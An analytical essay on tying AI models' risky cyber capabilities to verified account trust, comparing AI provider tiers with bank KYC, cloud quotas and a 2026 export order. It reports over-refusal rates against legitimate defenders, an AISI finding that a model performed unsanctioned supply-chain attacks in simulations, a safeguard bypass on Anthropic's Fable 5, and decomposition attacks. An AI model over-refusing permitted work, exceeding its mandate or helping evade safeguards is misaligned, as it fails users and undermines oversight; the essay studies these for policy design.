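# Tying Risky AI Agent Capabilities to Account Trust: How Tiered Access Works and Where It Fails

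## What it means to tie AI capabilities to account trust

Under trust-based gating, what an AI system will do for an account depends on what the provider knows about the account holder. OpenAI and Anthropic both run such schemes for computer security work, where the same help can be used to protect a system or break into it. Most users never notice these schemes, but professionals who ask for something risky do, because the answer changes once the provider has checked who they are.

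An engineer who has just patched a company's web servers against a published flaw will usually test the patch by writing a small working attack, a "proof of concept", and running it against a test copy of the server. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares how two accounts' requests for such an attack were answered, using a flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The ordinary account got either a warning about possible cybersecurity risk, with a link to apply for authorisation, or a partial answer that left out the exploit but offered a scanner for vulnerable versions, rules for searching logs and a write-up without the attack details. The approved account got a deliberately vulnerable server, a working exploit and instructions for running both.

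The example's next request was to try the exploit on a live server by running uname, a harmless command that prints details of the operating system. This time the approved account was refused too. GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, a variant that OpenAI reserved for defenders who had passed stronger checks, wrote the attack workflow, tried it on the local test server and gained access.

OpenAI picked these examples to explain its own programme, and one response per account is weak evidence of how often each account gets that response. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives rates from an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. The general model GPT‑5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary accounts and 2.0% for accounts at the lower of two approved levels. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, which only the higher level could use, completed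 95.0%. The lower level of approval therefore made almost no difference for the riskiest requests. OpenAI says it helps with work such as incident response and checking patches.

Each such level is called an access tier and has its own name, entry requirements and set of allowed work. An approved account mostly gains reduced refusals, meaning it is blocked less often in one risky field while other safeguards stay in force. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for example, loosens the company's cyber safeguards but not its biology safeguards. Blocks can come from the model's own training or from a safety classifier, a separate model that reads requests or outputs and blocks or flags the ones it rates as dangerous.

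These systems are also agentic, which means they run code, browse or use other software to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. In the React example, the approved user received files the system had written and commands for running them. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes models that can work alone for hours or even days, so one grant of permission may cover a long series of actions that no person reviews individually.

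### Why one rule for everyone fails

Writing an exploit is a dual-use capability, meaning that it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. An engineer testing a patch and an intruder attacking unpatched systems need the same code, and they may well ask for it in the same words. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives an example from biology, a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A student might ask this for coursework, but the answer could also help someone who wants to make a virus escape the immune system. Whether an answer does harm depends on who asked and why, which can't be reliably determined from the text of the request. A provider that applies a single rule to everyone therefore refuses some legitimate users (over-refusal) and helps some harmful ones (under-refusal), and making the rule stricter or looser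 reduces one error but increases the other.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI models wrongly refuse to help cyber defenders. The study used 2,390 prompts that students had typed during a US competition in which college teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every prompt was legitimate, so every refusal was a mistake. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, 34.3% of those about analysing malware and 43.8% of those about system hardening, the routine work of closing off ways into a computer. All three models date from 2024, and the study counted vague, generic advice as refusals, so these rates don't show how often current systems refuse.

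Oddly, students' prompts that mentioned permission, for instance by stating that the writer was on the defending team, drew refusals 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for the rest. Students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for something sensitive, which would produce the same pattern. When Campbell and colleagues reworded the prompts to remove the claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, though some of that drop could come from simply asking again. There is some reason to distrust such claims in any case, because anyone can type them, including attackers.

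Newer models still refuse defensive security work, and part of this is deliberate. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says its generally available models block most cyber work to limit what malicious users can do.

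A loose rule carries its own risks. OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber had found more than 400 flaws in a popular operating system kernel that could let an attacker gain higher privileges. Without access restrictions, anyone could run the same search and exploit the flaws before they were fixed. Loose rules also make what researchers call decomposition attacks easier. Wybitul explains that an attacker can split a request that would fail into a series of mundane questions that each get an answer.

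Campbell and colleagues hope that better classifiers can solve the problem without any checks on users. They want models that learn from past over-refusals and read more of the conversation to work out intent. Wybitul objects that the user also supplies the conversation and can fabricate it. Both seem right, but about different requests. A model that refuses to help harden a server has misjudged a harmless task, and better reading would fix that. But no amount of reading shows whether the person who wants a React exploit owns the server. Anthropic gives selected organisations its strongest cyber model through Project Glasswing. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, it conceded that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough to release such a model generally.

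### The four questions inside "trust"

If the conversation doesn't contain the facts a provider needs, the provider has to collect them some other way. "Trust" is a loose word for those facts, which cover who the user is, what they intend, whether they are competent to do the work, and whether their account is secure.

Anthropic requires applicants to provide information on all of these. An individual shows a passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie; a company gives its legal name, address and registration number. On intent, applicants describe their security work, and a company's in-house red team (staff who attack their own employer's systems to test them) must confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Evidence of competence includes professional certificates, public research and a redacted report from an earlier test. For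 account security, the organisation attests that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (the credentials programs use to connect to the model) at least every seven days.

A good answer to one question is little evidence about the others. A criminal can have a genuine passport. A respected tester can leave an API key in public code, giving whoever finds it the tester's permissions. A well-meaning beginner can aim an exploit at the wrong machine. OpenAI therefore requires individuals to register a physical security key in addition to proving their identity, and completing both steps still does not guarantee approval.

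Intent is the hardest of the four because no document shows it. A provider can get only evidence of authorisation and the knowledge that the applicant has a reputation, and perhaps a career, to lose. Wybitul writes that simple identity checks, which cost under two dollars per user, would mainly deter misuse and leave a trail for investigators. That works only while the person using the account is the one who passed the check. Account farming, which means creating or buying many accounts to use, rotate or sell, breaks the link. So does a relay, an intermediary that hides the real user by reselling access to a provider's model through accounts it controls. This is why know your customer (KYC), the duty that governments first set for banks, requires a bank to keep watching its customers' activity after identifying them and assessing their risk.

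### From structured access to differential access

The theory behind these schemes predates them. In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) argued that the debate over whether AI researchers should publish or withhold their models and code had missed an option. A model is both a file that people can copy and a tool, so a developer can let people use it without giving them the file. This approach, called structured access, means offering an AI system through a controlled service so that the provider can limit and monitor its use. Shevlane compares it to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

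The case for tying capabilities to account trust rests on Shevlane's argument that, when a technology has both good and bad uses, there is no "sweet spot" at which people know enough for only the good ones. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and had the full system. Published information also spreads and can't be recalled, whereas a provider can withdraw a feature or close an account.

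Shevlane divides the necessary controls into use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, and modification and reproduction controls, which stop people from altering or rebuilding the system to get around the use controls. A use control can be built into the software or into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer who does not want a language model to diagnose illnesses could strip medical text from its training data, or could vet users and turn away anyone who wants it for that. Trust-based gating belongs with the vetting, and the chapter mentions it almost in passing, as "tiered access for different types of actors". Account rules cannot control an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download and run, because it lacks modification and reproduction controls. Its user can retrain it to stop refusing requests, and there is no account to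 suspend.

Shevlane raises the objection that this approach puts a great deal of power in the hands of AI companies. One reply is that governments could set the rules, as they do when they forbid shops to sell alcohol to minors. Another is that open release doesn't distribute the power that matters, because each user can use the technology but has no say over how others use it. The second reply is fair, but it doesn't show that a company should have that say instead. The objection partly holds for the programmes of 2026. The US government helps review applications to Anthropic's highest tier, but the company may narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

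Structured access mainly aims to prevent harm. Differential access also aims to give defenders earlier or fuller access to a capability than potential attackers get. The argument for it, developed in 2025 with cybersecurity in mind, is that withholding a hacking ability from everybody does not keep it from every attacker. Some will use open-weight models slightly behind the best, some may steal a model, and an intelligence service can build its own. Meanwhile, law-abiding defenders go without and end up weaker relative to their attackers. On this view, the developer should choose whom to help as carefully as whom to refuse, with approaches that range from actively promoting low-risk abilities to denying almost everyone the most dangerous ones. A hospital or school with no staff to use the tool may gain little from permission alone, so the proposal also includes funding and practical support.

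The strength of the argument depends on how far behind the attackers' alternatives are. If attackers can already get an equivalent tool elsewhere, a gate mostly inconveniences defenders. If attackers are years behind, withholding the tool from everyone does less harm, although flaws that defenders could have fixed remain. Differential access makes most sense in between, when defenders have a head start and time to use it. OpenAI assumes this middle case when it describes a narrowing window in which to equip trusted defenders before attackers use AI at scale.

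Wybitul gives another reason to expect verification to do more good than harm. If a provider asks for verification only where it would otherwise have refused, honest users lose nothing. Safety does not suffer either if the checks keep out nearly all attackers, but the proposal includes no experiment to test that assumption. Requiring verification for answers that everyone can already get is harder to justify, because it burdens honest users. Even so, Wybitul estimates that a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries.

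### Trust compared with price, age and location

Providers also use the word "tier" for several other ways of sorting customers. OpenAI's developer page *Daybreak Blue* refers to usage tiers that rise automatically as a customer sends more requests and spends more money. Those tiers set how much a customer may use the service, and a criminal who pays can move up them like anyone else. Under OpenAI's trusted-access rules, by contrast, no contract or purchase guarantees entry, although individuals need a paid plan to apply.

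Trust-based gating differs from age and location rules because it needs evidence about the particular account holder, and the provider can revise its decision when that evidence changes. OpenAI requires individual applicants to be at least 18, but most adults meet that condition, and meeting it is not evidence of their purpose. A location rule treats everyone in a country alike, including hospital security teams and ransomware gangs.

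Access to the strongest language models was limited at first, then opened up, and has since narrowed again for certain work. In 2020, OpenAI offered GPT‑3 only to users it had approved and, as Shevlane recounts, judged sensitive applications case by case. By the time it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, open sign-up was normal and nearly all users met the same refusals. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (July 2024) still described proposals to require authorisation for dual-use capabilities as "currently hypothetical". OpenAI added safeguards specific to cybersecurity in 2025, according to its *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), and began its Trusted Access for Cyber pilot on February 5, 2026. In April it added tiers and set out to admit thousands of individuals. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* described this as a shift from restricting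 what models can do towards verifying who uses them. At the time, Anthropic was giving only about 40 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model. OpenAI introduced its present tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, in August, and Anthropic expanded its own verification programme to three tiers on October 6.

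## Identity rules in banking, cloud computing and export law

Governments have required banks to check their customers for decades, and AI companies adopted the practice later. Cloud companies limit what new accounts can do to protect themselves from fraud and spam. In June 2026 the US government took a cruder approach with an export order that immediately barred foreigners from two AI models. The bank rules have the longest record of the three, so they best show what a full scheme involves.

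### How a bank gets to know a customer

A US bank begins by collecting an applicant's name, date of birth, address and identification number (for most Americans, their Social Security number). It then checks these details against a document such as a driving licence, or against outside records such as a credit bureau's. If everything matches, the person exists and is probably the one applying, but the bank still doesn't know what they want the account for.

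Banks have more work to do when the customer is a company, because a criminal can use one to hide his identity. The bank has to find the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the company. US rules count anyone who holds at least 25% of it, plus one person with significant responsibility for running it. Until February 2026, banks had to repeat this check whenever the company opened another account. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects reports of suspected financial crime, then dropped that requirement. According to America's Credit Unions' *FinCEN Streamlines Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026), banks must still check when the company first becomes a customer, when they learn something that casts doubt on earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. FinCEN believed the change would cut unnecessary work without weakening the system,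 according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026).

Next the bank rates the customer's risk, based on facts such as the line of business, the countries involved and the payments the customer expects to make. A low rating can lead to simplified checks, with fewer documents and less frequent reviews. A high rating leads to enhanced checks, in which the bank may ask where the money came from and have a senior manager approve the relationship. Some customers get enhanced checks automatically. For example, international standards require them for senior foreign politicians because they have unusual opportunities to take bribes.

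The rating matters most after the account opens, because the bank can then compare the customer's behaviour with it. Suppose a bakery told its bank to expect a few thousand dollars a week in card payments. If it starts receiving six-figure transfers from abroad, monitoring software raises an alert and an employee investigates. If the employee finds no innocent explanation, such as the sale of a building, the bank files a suspicious-activity report with FinCEN, generally for transactions of $5,000 or more and within 30 days of spotting the problem. The bank may not tell the customer about the report, and the law protects it from being sued for filing one. Investigators can search reports from every bank together, so they can notice a scheme that looked harmless at each bank separately.

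Regulators are still extending this model. In June 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators published a joint proposal to cover issuers of stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value (*Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Customer Identification Program*, Federal Register, 2026).

### What the bank checks achieve and cost

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law enforcement agencies for *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020). About 72% had used reports from financial institutions in their investigations between 2015 and 2018.

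It is far less clear how much crime the system prevents. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows*, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (2011) put the share of laundered money that authorities seize or freeze worldwide at well under 1%, and probably around 0.2%. The estimate is old and rough, and it can't count crimes that people never attempted because they expected a bank to notice. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, authorities would be missing about 98% of the money.

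Much of the banks' effort goes into false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks and wants lighter rules, collected figures from 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). In a year, they reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious-activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4% of reports. The ratio of alerts to reports is stronger evidence than the follow-up rate, which understates how much investigators use the reports because they can search the database without contacting the bank.

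Small banks pay proportionally more to comply with these rules. GAO estimated that direct compliance costs at 11 US banks in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 to about $21 million. These costs were around 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest banks and under 1% at each of the three largest.

A rule also doesn't guarantee that anyone carries out the check. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2012) posed as customers and emailed company formation firms in 182 countries. International standards call for such firms to identify a company's real owners. Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. Banks often depend on these firms' paperwork to find out who owns a company.

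The checks also shut out people who pose little risk. Regulators can fine a bank for serving a criminal, but nobody fines it for turning away an honest shopkeeper who takes mostly cash, so many banks drop whole categories of customer, a practice known as de-risking. In a survey for *Bank Secrecy Act* (2018), GAO estimated that 80% of banks along the US border with Mexico had closed accounts because of money-laundering risk. A similar share had limited or refused accounts for types of customer that attract extra scrutiny from regulators. Some of those customers were no doubt laundering money, but a bank that excludes a whole category doesn't find out which ones.

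Other people never receive a risk rating because they lack the required documents. About a fifth of adults without an account gave this as a reason in the World Bank's *Global Findex Database 2017*. The Financial Action Task Force writes the international standards. In February 2025, more than thirty years after it issued the first ones, it amended them to require countries to allow and encourage simplified checks where the risk is low.

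### How cloud companies limit new accounts

Cloud companies rent out computers and software over the internet, and anyone with a payment card can usually sign up in minutes. Some of those cards are stolen, and some customers plan to send spam or to mine cryptocurrency and leave without paying. The companies mostly let people in and limit the damage a new account can do, rather than investigating every applicant as a bank does.

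Some cloud providers limit new accounts through restricted trials or low starting quotas. Google Cloud gives new customers $300 of free credit, but during the trial they can't attach graphics processors (the chips that cryptocurrency miners and AI developers want) or ask for higher limits. Amazon gives new accounts reduced quotas on Lambda, a service that runs customers' code on demand, and raises them automatically as the accounts use it.

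Every new account on Amazon's Simple Email Service, which businesses use to send receipts and newsletters, starts in a trial mode that Amazon calls a sandbox. The account can send at most 200 messages in 24 hours, at no more than one per second, and only to addresses the customer has verified or to Amazon's test mailboxes. These limits let an honest developer build and test a mailing system but make the account useless to a spammer.

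To leave the sandbox, the customer gives Amazon a website address and describes the mail it plans to send. Once Amazon approves the request, the account can email anyone, and its daily quota rises as it sends more mail that recipients want. Amazon puts the account under review if 5% of its messages bounce because the addresses don't exist, or if recipients mark 0.1% of them as spam. Amazon may stop the account from sending if bounces reach 10% or spam complaints reach 0.5%.

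This scheme requires very little information about the customer's identity. It relies on conduct, and the evidence comes from strangers who have no reason to flatter the sender. A patient spammer can still behave well for a month, or buy an account someone else has built up, so past good conduct is only moderate evidence about the future. But this evidence is easy to collect, and the scheme doesn't exclude people for lacking a passport.

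### Know your customer for computing power

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed applying banks' know-your-customer rules to companies that rent out the computing power, or "compute", used to train and run AI models. They were mainly concerned that someone could develop a dangerous model on rented machines without any government knowing. US export controls at the time restricted the sale of advanced chips but did not stop foreign customers from renting the same chips over the internet.

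The proposal gives the government four jobs. It would work with industry to set and update a compute threshold that covers only developers of the most advanced models. It would tell providers which records to keep and which high-risk customers to report. It would also build enough in-house expertise to design and enforce the scheme, and seek agreement with other countries so that customers couldn't avoid the rules by renting compute abroad. Egan and Heim argue that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, because a provider can limit a customer's compute or cut it off at any time, while chips are hard to take back once sold.

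The compute threshold is the most attractive part of the plan. Banks have to identify everyone who opens an account, but cloud providers would have to check only the very few customers who rent enough compute to train a frontier model. The threshold also limits what the plan could do about misuse of existing models, because having one write an exploit takes far less compute than any threshold that would spare ordinary customers.

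In January 2024, the Department of Commerce (2024) proposed a partly similar rule, based on presidential orders of 2021 and 2023. It covered US companies that provide "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented computing, storage and networking. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, each provider would have to run a customer identification programme, verify the identities of foreign customers, make sure that foreign resellers did the same, and report certain transactions involving large AI models that could help malicious hackers. A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them, so it would have to keep track of every customer's identity.

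The rule has stalled. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, listed it as proposed but not finalised, based on a March 2025 copy. A year later, *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reported that cloud providers still had no binding obligation to verify their customers. It cited Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government and had used restricted Nvidia chips through Amazon's cloud. The case became known only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

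Congress has considered several ways to close the gap. A bill drafted in January would order the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers (US Congress, 2026). On January 12 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let export-control officials regulate remote use of controlled items (Latham & Watkins, 2026). A third bill, introduced in June, would only allow cloud companies to report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily (IANS, *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole*, 2026).

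The Commerce Department then acted without a new law. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that the department's export-control agency had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows that position by controlling the chips. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

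This is closer to the proposal by Egan and Heim than to the rule of January 2024, because it starts from a threshold and leaves out small customers. It also depends on where the customer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so a data centre has to trace ownership much as a bank does. The user's citizenship, which the government had made the test in June, doesn't matter.

### The executive order and the June withdrawal

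On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity. It told officials to create a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would label a model a "covered frontier model". Developers could then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with the government to choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of new models.

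So the government's first move was to help decide which organisations get early access, and it now also has a role in reviewing applications to Anthropic's top tier. The threshold is secret. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, contrasts this secrecy with the European Union, whose AI Office can also demand access to models, but under powers set out in a published law. The paper asks who sets the tiers, on what criteria, and what recourse there is for those who are excluded. These are fair questions for companies too.

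Ten days after the order, the government imposed a mandatory restriction on Anthropic's models. On June 9, Anthropic had released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was for partners in Project Glasswing. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. After the government learned of this, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter on June 12 requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, wherever that person was. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone.

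The sources give two explanations for why Anthropic shut off all customers instead of only foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued that evening, said only that the full shutdown was the net effect of the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, explained that the order applied immediately and that there was "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also reports that Anthropic could not block only foreign persons at short notice. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts more weight on the breadth of the order, which covered foreigners in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff.

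These explanations are consistent with each other. A company can block most users in a given country by their internet addresses and billing details, but those don't show the citizenship of someone in Chicago. This account of events comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the order look unworkable. Even so, it is hard to see how any provider with hundreds of millions of users could have complied that evening in another way. The deadline mattered as much as the technology, because with several months' notice Anthropic could have asked for passports and served only the people whose passports showed a permitted citizenship.

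Ordinary identity checks would not have been enough to establish who was a US person. Anthropic had announced in April that it would start checking some users' IDs. But Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5* points out that driving licences in most US states do not show citizenship, and that foreigners on visas can get them. A foreign passport doesn't show that someone isn't a US person either, because US export rules treat permanent residents as US persons. Banks would have had the same trouble, because they also accept driving licences and their rules don't require them to establish that a customer is American.

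Both the scope and the legal basis were unusual. Commerce often sends companies private letters of this kind, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that they normally concern particular buyers, such as a Chinese firm ordering chip-making equipment. Mayer Brown notes that this letter applied to every foreign person worldwide, even though it relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. The letter also treated remote use of a model as an export, although Commerce had held since 2009 that remote use of cloud software was not one. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

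Commerce eased the restrictions in two steps, without checking anyone's nationality. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos 5 restriction, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. More than 100 US companies and federal agencies regained access to the model, according to Bove. For these users, the government now judged the employer instead of each person's citizenship, which is much easier. On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on Fable 5 after Anthropic had trained a new safety classifier, and access returned on July 1. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests.

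Anthropic disputed that there had been much to fix. Its tests showed that several weaker models could find the same flaws as Fable 5, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit demonstration. If so, the order kept foreigners away from something they could get elsewhere, including from Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders have only the company's side. But the government's concern turned out to be about a safeguard, which a nationality rule is poorly suited to repair, and both sides accepted a remedy that changed what the model would do for everybody.

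The episode also affected Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, which confirmed on June 26 that it would release its GPT‑5.6 models first to a limited number of organisations vetted by the federal government. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did not want this to become "the long-term default". By early August the administration had reportedly finished the voluntary framework but declined to publish it, which led the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) to call it voluntary in name only. The think tank leans against this administration, but after June a developer would have reason to hesitate before declining to take part.

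### What carries over to AI accounts

An AI provider can copy the order of a bank's checks almost unchanged: identify the applicant, find out who owns or controls a company, rate the risk, and examine riskier cases more closely. FinCEN's February 2026 change is also worth copying, because it ties repeat checks to a reason for doubt, so a long-standing customer doesn't have to keep proving the same thing. For an AI provider, that reason might be a new owner or a sudden switch from reviewing code to attacking live servers.

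Monitoring is much harder for AI providers to copy. Every bank transfer has an amount, a date, a sender and a recipient, and software can compare these across millions of accounts. AI providers have to interpret free text, code and the actions of agents. However, they can read what the customer asked for and what the model produced, while a bank sees only that money moved. That helps with plainly malicious requests, but much less with dual-use ones like the React exploit. If banks raise 25 alerts for each report even with their tidy data, an AI provider should probably expect a worse ratio.

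Cloud quotas are limited in a different way because they work better against activities that need volume, such as sending spam or scanning thousands of systems for a flaw. A cap of 200 messages makes a spammer's business worthless, but an attacker may need only one working exploit, which they could get on an account's first day without coming near any quota. Amazon also hears from the recipients of bad email within hours. The victim of an exploit may not notice for months and is unlikely to know which AI system helped to write it, so an attacker can do serious harm while their account keeps a clean record.

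The largest difference between banks and AI providers is in the law. A bank that finds a suspicious customer must report it, is legally protected when it does, and contributes to a database that investigators can search alongside every other bank's reports. AI providers have no equivalent shared duty, and they mostly write their own rules on whom to admit and expel. Someone whom one company bans for attempted hacking can apply to a competitor the next day. After the June episode, Anthropic promised to tell the government promptly about significant patterns of misuse and proposed a common scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting around a model's safeguards. These voluntary commitments by one company could grow into something like the banks' system, though the banks' own results are a reason not to expect too much from it.

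## Choosing which capabilities to restrict

A provider can leave a capability open to every account, open it only to approved accounts, or close it to everyone. Anyone can use Anthropic's general models to review code, patch known flaws and look for vulnerabilities in their own software. Classifiers may interrupt malware analysis or exploit validation unless the account is approved. Helping someone hold a hospital's files for ransom should be closed to everyone, because no honest customer needs it.

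"Cybersecurity" is far too broad to sort this way. A provider should first break it into tasks as specific as "write an exploit for a flaw that already has a patch", then put each task through the same steps:

1. If an attacker gains little from it beyond what free tools already offer, open it to all.
2. If legitimate users have no need for it, close it to everyone.
3. If so few of the accounts asking for it are malicious that the benefits outweigh the harm anyway, open it to all.
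4. If checks on account holders and monitoring of their work would tip the balance, open it to approved accounts. Otherwise, close it.

The provider also has to repeat the exercise, because free tools improve and so do safeguards.

### Promote, manage or deny by default

The 2025 differential access proposal sorts more coarsely, by how good a model is at hacking. The developer scores the model from zero (no skill) through apprentice, practitioner and expert levels to six (the skill of a well-resourced state). The highest score in any area counts, so a model that scores two in one area and five in another is treated as a five. The developer then picks one of three approaches.

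"Promote access" suits weaker models, as well as stronger ones that free models already match. The developer spreads the model as widely as it can, perhaps by publishing the weights or paying defenders to adopt it. "Manage access" suits models of intermediate capability. Approved users get more access than the public, and the developer monitors how they use it. "Deny by default" is for models that could give a small criminal gang the abilities of a state, or find flaws faster than software makers can fix them. A few carefully chosen defenders still get access. Only the most extreme version, which limits access to the developer and governments, comes close to closing off a capability altogether.

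The proposal also requires defenders to be more mature to use more dangerous models. Maturity here means how well an organisation protects its own systems and whether its staff can put the tool to use. In one illustrative scheme, makers of major operating systems get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and researchers can use it to write proof-of-concept exploits but can't get a detailed plan for attacking a named target, and everyone else gets the model with its normal safeguards.

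Requiring maturity makes sense because a careless organisation can have its access stolen. But the rule favours the organisations that need the least help. A water utility with one overworked IT administrator is vital to its customers but not at all mature. The proposal would give such organisations extra support, or protect them through security companies that each serve many customers. For the most dangerous capabilities, the model's operator could run test attacks on the utility's behalf and share only the findings. That seems the best of these options, though it would need funding.

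### Limiting the model as well as the user

In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) propose three tiers of access that regulators, rather than developers, would run. Tier 1, for learning, consists of deliberately limited models that anyone may download and use anonymously. Tier 2, for research and business, allows more capable models, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises. Tier 3 covers models at or near the frontier, which only vetted organisations could use, for vetted purposes and with full logging. They also propose a ceiling on capability and autonomy, above Tier 3, beyond which nobody should build or run a system.

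Four factors determine a system's tier: its capability, its autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and a combined measure of its declared purpose and demonstrated safety. Each factor corresponds to a tier, and the system gets the highest of the four. A developer therefore can't get a powerful model into Tier 1 by declaring it a teaching aid.

Limiting the model protects against jailbreaks better than training it to refuse, because a user can't trick a small model into using a skill it never had. But MAIAM classifies whole systems, so a frontier model that is good at hacking goes into Tier 3 for every purpose, and even someone who wanted it to edit a letter would need vetting. Under account-based gating, the same model can edit letters for anyone and write exploits only for approved users.

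MAIAM also sets no numerical cut-offs of its own, so a designer couldn't use it today to place a particular model. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme depends on capable institutions and a young science of evaluation, that it would concentrate capability in fewer hands, and that some developers would publish powerful models anyway.

### What agents add

A skill that is safe in a chat can be dangerous in an agentic tool. In the React example, the ordinary account received a scanner for vulnerable versions, which is reasonable to give to anyone. An agent with internet access could run that scanner against thousands of strangers' servers and then try to exploit the vulnerable ones.

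Toh and Jain's autonomy scale captures part of this difference. At level 0, a system only answers prompts. At level 1, it uses tools one step at a time, with a person confirming each step. At level 2, it carries out plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it acts for long periods with authority over outside systems. At level 4, it can acquire resources, create further agents or change its own deployment. Levels 3 and 4 count towards placing a system in Tier 3, even if its capability alone would put it in Tier 2.

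The length of a run also matters, because more time lets an agent try more approaches and recover from mistakes. The Decoder reported a study by Lyptus Research that measured hacking tasks by how long they take a person. GPT‑5.3 Codex could handle tasks of about 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes), and tasks of 10.5 hours with ten million. A provider that tests its model on short runs but sells long ones will therefore underestimate the model's capabilities.

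An agent that holds an administrator's password can delete a company's backups without any hacking skill, because it doesn't need to exploit a flaw. Scale also matters because one customer can run many agents at once, so a task that would do little damage on one machine may do a lot on ten thousand.

When deciding what to restrict, a designer should consider both the capability and the conditions under which it is used. For example, looking for flaws in code the user uploads can be open to all, while probing live internet addresses for the same flaws might require approval.

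Agents can also take harmful actions that the customer never asked for, and vetting the customer doesn't prevent these. In September 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that OpenAI's GPT‑6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with software or services that other organisations rely on.

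### What may lie behind a gate

AISI has also tested such models with their cyber safeguards off. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT‑5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, failed every time.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, called Zero Energy, which belongs to a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI planted a weak route in its earlier networks for models to find, but not in this one. Each model started on a computer connected to the network, without login details for the company's systems. Its only instruction was to take control of the research division's Windows machines by recovering the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password.

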